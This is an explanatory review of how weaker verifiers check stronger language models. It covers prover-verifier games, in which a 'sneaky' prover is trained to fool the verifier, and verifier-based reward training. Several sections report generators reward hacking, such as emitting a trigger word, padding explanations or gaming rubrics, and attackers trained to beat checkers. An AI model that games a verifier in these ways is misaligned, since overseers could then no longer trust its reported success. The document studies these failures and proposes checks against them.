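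The pilot should also show whether two generators fail on the same problems. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B both solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Splitting the budget between them raised the success rate by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

The selection method also needs testing. Iyengar ranked answers by the combined score from Weaver, a system of many weak verifiers, and reached 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with 81% for LLM judges. On GPQA, the same approach reached only about 43%, less than a single judge's verdict. This conflicts with the large lead over majority voting that Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported for Weaver on GPQA. Until someone explains the difference, a developer should not assume that Weaver's lead will carry over to new problems.

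All these tests drew the pilot and the later problems from the same benchmark, so they show how well a plan transfers to similar problems, but not to a new kind of task. A change of generator can also make a pilot useless. Iyengar used the oldest of 175 software-agent systems to predict how many problems the later ones would solve together, and every method's forecast was far too low when the pilot was small.

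## Training a generator to be checkable by a weaker verifier

The methods so far do not change how the generator writes its answers. A developer can also train the generator to write answers that a weaker checker can judge reliably. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this on grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using a training game in which the generator is called the prover. They call a solution legible if the checker can tell whether it is right.

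Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions less legible. When Kirchner and colleagues did this, the model's accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily optimised ones.

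### The game and its theorem

The game has a verifier and a prover, and a prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. Training rewards the prover for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's next training set, so tricks that fooled it before should stop working.

The game aims at two properties:

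- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover from the same model family could write.

Completeness requires a TPR of 1 only on the helpful prover's solutions. The verifier may reject correct solutions written in other ways, so a weak verifier can require a simple format that the helpful prover learns to use. Soundness requires an FPR of 0 even against a prover trained to fool the verifier, which is much stricter than a low FPR on ordinary mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also distinguishes a limit on false acceptance that holds for every prover from an average error over a set of tasks.

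Kirchner and colleagues proved that both properties hold exactly when the verifier and the provers are in a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first, taking into account the provers' best responses, and no player can gain by changing strategy. The proof shows that whenever either property fails, some player can gain by changing. For example, if the verifier gives any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover can gain by switching to that solution, and the verifier then makes an error it could have avoided.

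The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. Real language models sample their answers at random and can represent only some of these rules. The proof also assumes that at least one of the possible verifiers makes no errors, which may not hold when the verifier is a deliberately small model. Even if an equilibrium exists, training is not guaranteed to find it.

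Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show how much such results depend on the permitted strategies. They found that in the original prover-verifier game, which *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced for yes/no problems, equilibria match valid proof systems only under certain restrictions on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, they found a case where being in equilibrium was neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. This counterexample doesn't refute the later theorem, which concerns a different game.

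### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, lightly trained on written maths solutions. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to a grade-school set and randomly gave half of the combined set to the verifier and half to the provers. Both models restarted from their original weights in every round, and only the verifier's training data changed.

A round begins with the verifier. It learns from solutions by the starting model and by the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each. For a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the comparison loss is

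−log σ(*V*(correct) − *V*(wrong)), with σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *V* is the verifier's score. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Because only differences matter here, a small penalty on *V*² keeps the scores centred near zero.

The prover then trains on the other half of the problems, with its role picked at random each time. It writes several solutions to a problem, and the training procedure subtracts their average score from each solution's score. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 2 points above the average and for any solution that scores below it.

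| Role and answer | 2 points above average | Below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | +2 | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −2 | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −2 | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | +2 | −1 |

This departs from the theorem, which assumes that any answer suited to the role earns more than any unsuited one, because here an unconvincing solution loses reward even if its answer suits the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theorem, with a fixed penalty for every unsuited answer, but it worked less well. With that reward, helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. They suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. With the reward in the table, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance in the last round.

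In the main run, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Some other runs used a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps instead. The helpful prover's accuracy tended to fall late in each round, possibly because both roles share one set of weights. According to OpenAI, the whole procedure ends once the sneaky prover can no longer produce convincing wrong solutions.

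OpenAI gives an example of how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and so gave the father's age as 75. To catch the second mistake, a checker has to compare the solution with the question.

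### How much weaker the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues kept the prover the same and varied the verifier's size, measured by pretraining compute.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened over the rounds |
|---|---|
| 10^−4 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility |
| 10^−3 to 10^−1.8 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover needed more steps to succeed |
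| 1 | The verifier didn't become more robust, and the prover was accurate but hard to read |

The verifier is useful when its compute is between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's. With the smallest verifier, the prover's answer to the question about Shawna's father repeatedly stated that it would "define some useful concepts" and gave a total of 385 dollars.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. They also suggest that the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes when the two are the same size. A large verifier might also solve grade-school problems itself and compare answers, in which case the prover would gain little from explaining its steps.

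They warn that poor settings could also explain the failures at both ends, because they tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data only for the 10^−3 verifier and used the same mix for the other sizes. The experiment also used only one prover size, so it can't distinguish the effect of the size ratio from the effect of the verifier's own ability. A verifier that seems too weak for a large prover may be too weak for grade-school maths in general. Varying the prover's size as well would separate the two effects.

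To test the verifiers' soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them, using three rewards. Two of these attacks counted as successful if 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and those wrong answers scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct answers. The third attack rewarded a high score whether or not the answer was correct, and it counted as successful if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

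Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 10^−2 of the prover's compute. A verifier with 10^−3 remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. These results measure how long it takes to find a flaw, and a longer or different attack might still succeed. An equal-sized verifier that doesn't improve over the rounds may still have started out harder to fool than a small one.

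### Tests with people

The main human test used solutions from the run with the 10^−3 verifier. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training.

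People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, the prover was much more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were just as legible. The test left out about a third of the problems in each round, those where all 128 sampled solutions were correct or all were wrong. As the prover improved, more easy problems would have been excluded, so excluding them probably made the later rounds harder to judge and can't easily explain the improvement.

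But the wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's accidental mistakes. The evidence on deliberately misleading ("sneaky") solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had one minute per solution. They became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, which the paper's abstract presents as a main finding. The pilot showed the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have lowered accuracy even if the solutions hadn't become more misleading, and practice could have hidden part of a real decline.

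GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the sneaky solutions separately support the finding. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating stayed very low, so the later solutions were mostly sound, with a flaw in one place. The pilot also provides the only human judgments for the equal-sized verifier, so the main test supports better legibility at just one size ratio.

### The accuracy cost and a separate translator

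According to OpenAI, the game achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy in exchange for legible solutions a legibility tax.

This may overstate how much accuracy must be lost to make solutions legible. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so any pressure to write simply could also have limited its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a readable solution. They also note that stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible model to compare with.

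Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried the two-model approach. They trained a solver for correct answers and then left it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's output in one of two roles:

- The faithful translator has to give the same answer as the solver and convince the verifier.
- The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

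Their theorem is similar to the earlier one, but completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the faithful translator's solution when the answer is correct, not that every answer be right. An equilibrium then corresponds to a faithful translator and a verifier that is complete and sound.

The solver and translator were Llama-2-7b-chat models. The verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, was about a fifth their size, a much smaller gap than in the OpenAI experiment. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

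| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's setup almost guaranteed that it would keep the solver's accuracy, because its prompt includes the solver's final answer and its reward penalises any other answer. It copied the answer 99.8% of the time. This avoids the loss of accuracy but doesn't show that the translations are easy to check.

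The comparison with the ordinary game is also less clear than it looks. In Kim and Lee's version, the game achieved only 27% of the solver's gain over the untrained model, compared with half in OpenAI's. Kim and Lee point out that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the low accuracy. A fairer comparison would let the prover reason privately first.

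Kim and Lee did no tests with people, and one of their examples shows why such tests are needed. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator gave 126 as the answer. The faithful solution is shorter than the original but harder to check, because its working is nearly the same as the sneaky one's and a verifier has to do the missing addition itself to tell which is right.

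The faithful translator must also write up the solver's wrong answers, which occur on 43% of the test problems. In the theoretical game, the translator earns more reward when such a write-up is convincing. The reward in the experiment gives no bonus for this, but with the published settings it still penalises below-average scores more than above-average ones. A test with people should therefore include translations of the solver's mistakes, to see whether the clearer writing makes them easier or harder to spot.

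### Training for a weaker reader

Another way to make reasoning usable by a weaker model is to have that model finish it during training. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator. They cut off each of its solutions after 30–90% of its length and had a smaller model, the receiver, write the rest. A right answer from the receiver earned the generator ten times as much reward as a right answer of its own.

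The table shows the trained generator's own accuracy on MATH-500, without the receiver's help.

| Receiver during training | One answer | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 74.0% | 82.0% |

Training a generator to be checkable can reduce its accuracy, but doesn't always. The generator lost no accuracy with a receiver from the same family, but lost about two points on single answers with the Llama receiver. A Llama 3.1 generator with a Llama receiver did worse on single answers than one trained only for correct answers (45.0% against 50.0%), but better with majority voting (63.4% against 59.8%).

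But finishing a solution is a different task from checking one. The receiver never has to reject anything, and a partial solution that already states the answer also earns the reward. Lee and colleagues didn't use a sneaky role or human judges, so their results don't show whether readers would catch more mistakes.

### What grade-school maths can show about harder tasks

The game depends on known answers, which determine both the verifier's labels and the provers' rewards. On grade-school problems, a right answer usually means sound reasoning, but on olympiad problems it often doesn't, according to the expert labels in ProcessBench. Using only final answers to train on olympiad problems would reward the helpful prover for many flawed solutions and teach the verifier to accept them. Avoiding this would require step labels or formal proofs.

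If the answers to a set of problems aren't known, a developer would have to hope that legibility learned on other problems transfers to them. Kirchner and colleagues think this may work if the training problems are diverse enough, but they trained on one dataset and didn't test this idea.

The human results have a similar limit. The contractors were short of time, but most could probably have solved a grade-school problem in a few minutes. The experiment suggests that solutions a small model can check are also easier to check for a hurried person who understands the subject. It provides little evidence about people who couldn't solve the problem at all, the case that matters most for checking models more capable than people.

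Clearer writing helps less when checking depends on outside knowledge. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models partial reasoning from 12 open reasoning models and measured how often they could finish it correctly. The small models tended to do worse with reasoning from more accurate models (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th on this measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking first despite being one of the next most accurate.

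Roytburg and colleagues then had small models judge whether complete reasoning was correct. On MATH, a larger share of the small models' rejections were justified when the reasoning came from a more legible model (correlations of about 0.9 for one checker). On the science questions in GPQA, this pattern did not remain after they accounted for length. They suggest that a small model can follow a written-out calculation but can't confirm a scientific fact it doesn't know. They didn't train any model to be more legible, so the MATH result is only a correlation.

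A verifier that can ask questions might do better than one that only reads a finished solution. In complexity theory, one message from the prover is enough for problems in NP, whose answers have short, checkable proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day show that several rounds of messages extend this to PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. These results assume the verifier carries out its checks reliably.

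In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried such conversations with existing models, without further training. The prover splits its argument into three to five claims, and the verifier accepts, rejects or questions the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The table compares accepted answers that the prover never changed to all other answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a broad set of expert-level questions.

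| Prover and verifier | Questions | Accepted unchanged: correct | All others: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The same pair of models that separated good answers from bad ones on GPQA failed on the harder exam. Sedoc and colleagues attribute the failure to Haiku questioning claims it partly understood and accepting those it couldn't assess. The stronger pairs did better, but both models changed at once, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the verifier. The method also assumes that the prover defends its real best answer, so it doesn't test what a sneaky prover could achieve.

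These results suggest that the useful range of verifier sizes depends on the task. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute may follow grade-school arithmetic but be useless on research-level science, however clearly the prover writes. A developer who wants to use the game on harder problems should repeat the size comparison on those problems, with newly trained attackers. If people will do the final checking, they should judge the attackers' solutions as well as the helpful prover's.

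## Using a verifier as the reward in training

Error rates measured before training may stop holding once a generator learns from the verifier's scores, because the answers being judged change even if the verifier doesn't. The generator's remaining mistakes become harder to catch as it improves, a pattern Zhou and colleagues found when they compared generators. Training also reinforces any wrong answer that the verifier accepts, so the generator writes more answers like it. The sneaky prover was rewarded for fooling the verifier, but an ordinary generator can also learn to fool it without anyone intending that.

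Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are correct, 65% contain ordinary mistakes, and 5% are wrong but include a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary mistakes, so its FPR is 0.16. Suppose that after training, 40% of answers are correct, 20% contain ordinary mistakes, and 40% are wrong but include the phrase. The FPR is now 0.70, although the verifier has not changed. The average reward has doubled from 0.39 to 0.78, while accuracy has risen by only 10 percentage points.

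Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The generator writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the generator learns nothing from that problem.

### The same faulty verifier in selection and training

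*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) used the same degraded verifiers for selection and training, with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model generating answers to GSM8K problems. One verifier compared answers with the answer key but had 10% of its verdicts flipped at random. Another checked only whether the answer had the required format. For selection, the verifier chose among 32 answers to each of 512 questions. For training, it supplied the reward for 80 steps, and an exact grader then scored the trained model's single answer to each of 1,319 test questions.

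The untrained model's accuracy was 0.209 on the selection questions and 0.183 on the test questions. The table shows how much of the exact verifier's gain each degraded verifier kept. Each degraded verifier has two training runs.

| Verifier | Best-of-32 | Gain kept | After training | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.772 | 100% | 0.444 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% | 0.421 and 0.459 | 91% and 106% |
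| Format only | 0.213 | 1% | 0.260 and 0.225 | 30% and 16% |

Randomly flipping 10% of verdicts hurts selection because each selection depends on a few verdicts about one problem. If 2 of 32 answers are correct, the verifier accepts on average about 1.8 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is correct only about 38% of the time. In training, the verifier scores about 20,000 answers over the 80 steps, and the roughly 2,000 flipped verdicts don't consistently favour any kind of mistake. Correct answers still receive higher rewards on average, so the updates mostly point in the right direction.

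Selection with the noisy verifier still gained 32 points over a single answer, more than training gained with the exact verifier, so the percentages don't mean that training is the better use of a faulty verifier. However, selection needed 32 answers per question, and the question sets differed. Hou trained with the exact verifier only once, so the 106% is probably due to chance.

### Why random errors average out

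With a flip rate of ε, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one receives ε. The difference is 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 at a 10% flip rate. More generally, when the verifier's errors are random, the difference is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR). Subtracting the group's average reward removes any reward that all answers share, so this difference determines the direction of learning. The generator learns to be correct more often if the difference is positive, learns nothing useful if it is zero, and learns to be wrong if it is negative.

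The flips also change the spread of rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation does not exactly cancel the smaller difference between correct and wrong answers, contrary to Hou's argument. In a large group with 20% correct answers, 10% flips reduce the normalised difference from 2.5 to 1.8. The optimiser, Adam, rescales its updates and can make up for some of this. On a separate validation set, two runs with 30% flips kept 61% and 83% of the gain, compared with 99% for a run with 10% flips.

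*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that tolerance for random errors varies widely. In one study, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. The distribution of flips also matters. In another study, flipping whole groups of rewards up to 15% of the time lowered scores by less than two points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

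Equal values of TPR − FPR don't guarantee equal results either. In a coding experiment where TPR − FPR was 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) cites a grade-school maths study that found false rejections more damaging, so a developer can't assume that one kind of error is always worse.

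### Why systematic errors can take over

A systematic error depends on something about the answer, such as its format or a particular phrase. More samples don't average it out, because the verifier makes the same error each time. With Hou's format-only reward, for example, about 94% of the untrained model's answers already had the right format, and training raised this to 97%. The reward was then near its maximum, but it was the same for correct and wrong answers in that format.

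The damage is greater when a feature earns reward for wrong answers and the generator can easily produce it. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the generator didn't exploit it because the advantage was too small. In another experiment, an LLM judge accepted answers that only opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the generator's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

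A low FPR before training is therefore only weak evidence that the verifier will be reliable during training. If the generator rarely writes the trigger at first, the trigger barely affects the measured rate, but training can make it common. If the generator never writes the trigger, training can't reinforce it. Some systematic errors also stay harmless. In Zhang's study of leaky code tests, the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points, and the share of solutions wrongly rewarded didn't grow over 800 steps.

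### An experiment with an exactly known reward

In most experiments, the "true" reward comes from another imperfect grader. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by choosing a task where a program can calculate the true reward. An access policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A 4-billion-parameter model must explain which features led to the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that determines the decision. The true reward combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of necessary features that the explanation cites.

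They then trained the model against degraded versions of this reward. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. This test uses prepared explanations of known quality, so it doesn't need a generator. The model's true score started at 0.731.

| Training verifier | Selection error | True score after training | What happened |
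|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 | Little harm |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | Noise swamped the signal |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | The model padded its explanations |
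| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | The reward stopped varying |

A model can exploit the sufficiency verifier by citing irrelevant features alongside the ones that matter. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The explanation passed because the eight together were enough to determine the decision. In the first run, the verifier's average score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

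The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage, because almost every explanation stated the right decision. The rewards in a group were therefore usually equal, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The 15% noise did more harm than Hou's 10% flips because each explanation involves ten features, so about 80% of explanations had at least one feature misread.

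A verifier that gives the wrong scores can still be useful if it ranks answers correctly. One verifier was missing a policy rule and scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average, but the models trained with it still reached 0.875 and 0.840. An LLM judge that ranked explanations well also did no measurable harm in the one run that used it.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training program and a second model family. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was statistically clear in seven. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they couldn't explain the difference. The test before training therefore predicts the kind of failure better than it predicts the size.

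### Weak and strong verifiers in medicine and science

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often score responses with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A verifier decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same responses but didn't affect training.

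With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score improved much less and then stalled. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores rose together. To see what the generator was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not 25 steps earlier, and measured what share of them, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected.

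| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This share can rise even if the number of new errors stays the same. If a generator gains 60 real credits and 40 false ones, the share is 40%. If it later gains 20 real credits and another 40 false ones, the share is 67%. The measure is therefore most useful alongside the panel's overall score. HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, also provided evidence of harm. On it, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B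 kept its gains to the end.

A larger generator didn't solve the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical verifier, the share of rejected new credits rose by about 25 percentage points for generators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false new credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both credited responses that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely addressed the right topic. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact percentages could change if someone repeated the experiment.

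A better verifier also can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% went to checking facts or avoiding unwanted content. HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly reward inclusion, so a higher score there doesn't rule out this problem.

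### Changing only the verifier

Two other studies kept the generator fixed and varied the verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Command model to follow instructions, using a checklist for each prompt. It measured the model's score after 200 steps on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check.

| Verifier during training | IFEval score |
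|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.89% |
| The initial model itself | 73.83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.00% |
| Exact program | 87.20% |

Replacing the 20-billion-parameter verifier with the 120-billion one added 1.6 points. Keeping the smaller verifier but replacing the generated checklists with the true list of requirements added 3.5 points. A developer who already has a reasonable verifier may therefore gain more from improving the criteria than from using a larger model.

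Splitting the judgment into checklist items also made the verifier more reliable. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses, its TPR was 0.48 and its FPR 0.34, a difference of 0.14. When it judged individual requirements, the rates were 0.87 and 0.28, a difference of 0.59. However, a response can receive most of the reward while failing an essential requirement.

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained a smaller generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with eight verifiers. The reward was the likelihood the verifier assigned to the generator's text, not whether the answer was correct. LLM judges then compared the trained generator with the untrained one, and a 50% win rate meant no difference. The largest verifier, Gemma 4 E4B, tied for the best result at 70.0%, and larger verifiers generally did better. But a verifier with random weights reached 55.8%,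 so not all of the gain came from what the verifier had learned.

Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains didn't carry over to the Llama and OLMo models tested, and researchers still disagree about the cause. A rising test score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works unless the developer also trains a control model with random rewards.

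### Freezing the verifier or training it too

If the generator's answers change during training, the developer can update the verifier too. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tested this without an answer key, using Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and verifier. When they froze the verifier, its error rate, counting both false acceptances and false rejections, rose above 0.35 as the generator improved. When they trained both, the error rate fell.

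The table shows the results on AIME 2025.

| Model | One answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| Trained with a frozen verifier | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Trained with an updated verifier | 18.2% | 47.0% |

With a frozen verifier, training barely improved single answers, and it reduced coverage. AIME has only 30 problems, but updating the verifier also gave better results on the other four benchmarks in this comparison. Better verdicts may not explain the whole gain, because the solver and verifier share weights in the updated version, so practice at checking may also have made the model better at solving.

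Without an answer key, the "truth" comes from the model's own answers. Li and colleagues chose the label for each problem according to how many of the sampled answers agreed:

- **At least 60% agree:** the majority answer is the label, and it also trains the verifier.
- **Between 40% and 60% agree:** the majority answer is the label, but the verifier isn't used or trained.
- **Less than 40% agree:** the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The label is the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks. If none passes, training skips the problem.

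*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also started from majority answers. Even when the majority answer is wrong, many rewards can be correct. If the right answer is $34 and the majority answer is $42, an answer of $50 correctly gets no reward. But training makes the answers more alike, so more of them become $42 and are wrongly rewarded. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% with majority voting alone, but stayed above 90% when a verifier trained alongside the generator filtered out doubtful majorities.

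The updated verifier was still lenient. Its FPR, the share of wrong answers it accepted, fell from about 78% to just over 50%, and it rejected only about 5% of correct answers. (The paper uses "false positive rate" for the share of correct answers rejected.) Updating the verifier still helped the generator, which reached 69.0% on MATH-500 with an updated verifier and 64.6% with a frozen one. The frozen verifier did no better than majority voting alone, which gave 65.1%.

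A verifier trained on majority answers can learn to spot bad reasoning if the majority is right on most problems, but it can't reliably correct a mistake that the model makes consistently across many problems. Adding some correct labels from outside the model helps. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one study, labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

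Training both roles can also produce a verifier that rejects too much or approves too much. In one of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, the verifier learned to reject almost everything, and the generator's accuracy then collapsed. Their own method avoids this partly by training the verifier on equal numbers of answers labelled correct and wrong. Dash and colleagues saw the opposite problem when they rewarded a model based on its own verdicts. The model could raise its reward simply by approving more answers, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

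To prevent this, Dash and colleagues kept training the verifier on examples with known labels. They also added recent responses on which repeated checks mostly agreed, and penalised it for approving responses that had failed the checklist. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This improved on the starting model, but by much less than the same model gained from a separate, stronger verifier.

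### Checks to run during training

The most important check is to score every checkpoint with a grader that doesn't supply the reward. Hou initially used the training reward for validation too, and the format-only runs appeared to have nearly perfect accuracy. The table lists this check and others that can reveal more specific problems.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Score held-out problems with a separate grader | The training reward rises while this score stalls or falls | The generator is exploiting the verifier |
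| Measure TPR and FPR again on the generator's latest answers | FPR rises, or TPR − FPR approaches zero | The verifier no longer separates right from wrong well enough |
| Have a stronger panel judge newly credited criteria | The panel rejects a growing share | More of the apparent progress is false |
| Count groups in which every answer gets the same reward | Nearly all groups do | The reward has saturated, or the problems are too hard |
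| Read high-scoring answers and track repeated phrases, citations and length | Empty, padded or formulaic answers become common | The generator has found a feature that earns reward |
| Test a co-trained verifier on fixed, labelled examples | It accepts or rejects almost everything | The verifier has collapsed |
| Measure coverage as well as single-answer accuracy | Coverage falls | The answers are becoming too alike |
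| Compare responses with the original model's without using the rubric | Judges prefer the original model | The rubric omits something important |

No single sign is conclusive. In the medical runs, for example, responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, so length alone wouldn't have shown which verifier the generator was exploiting.

A panel of frontier models may be too expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for rubric training, the self-internalization gap. The generator first writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The developer measures how much the generator's probability of producing those responses falls when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the generator learns to meet the criteria without the rubric in its prompt, and training should stop when the gap stops shrinking.

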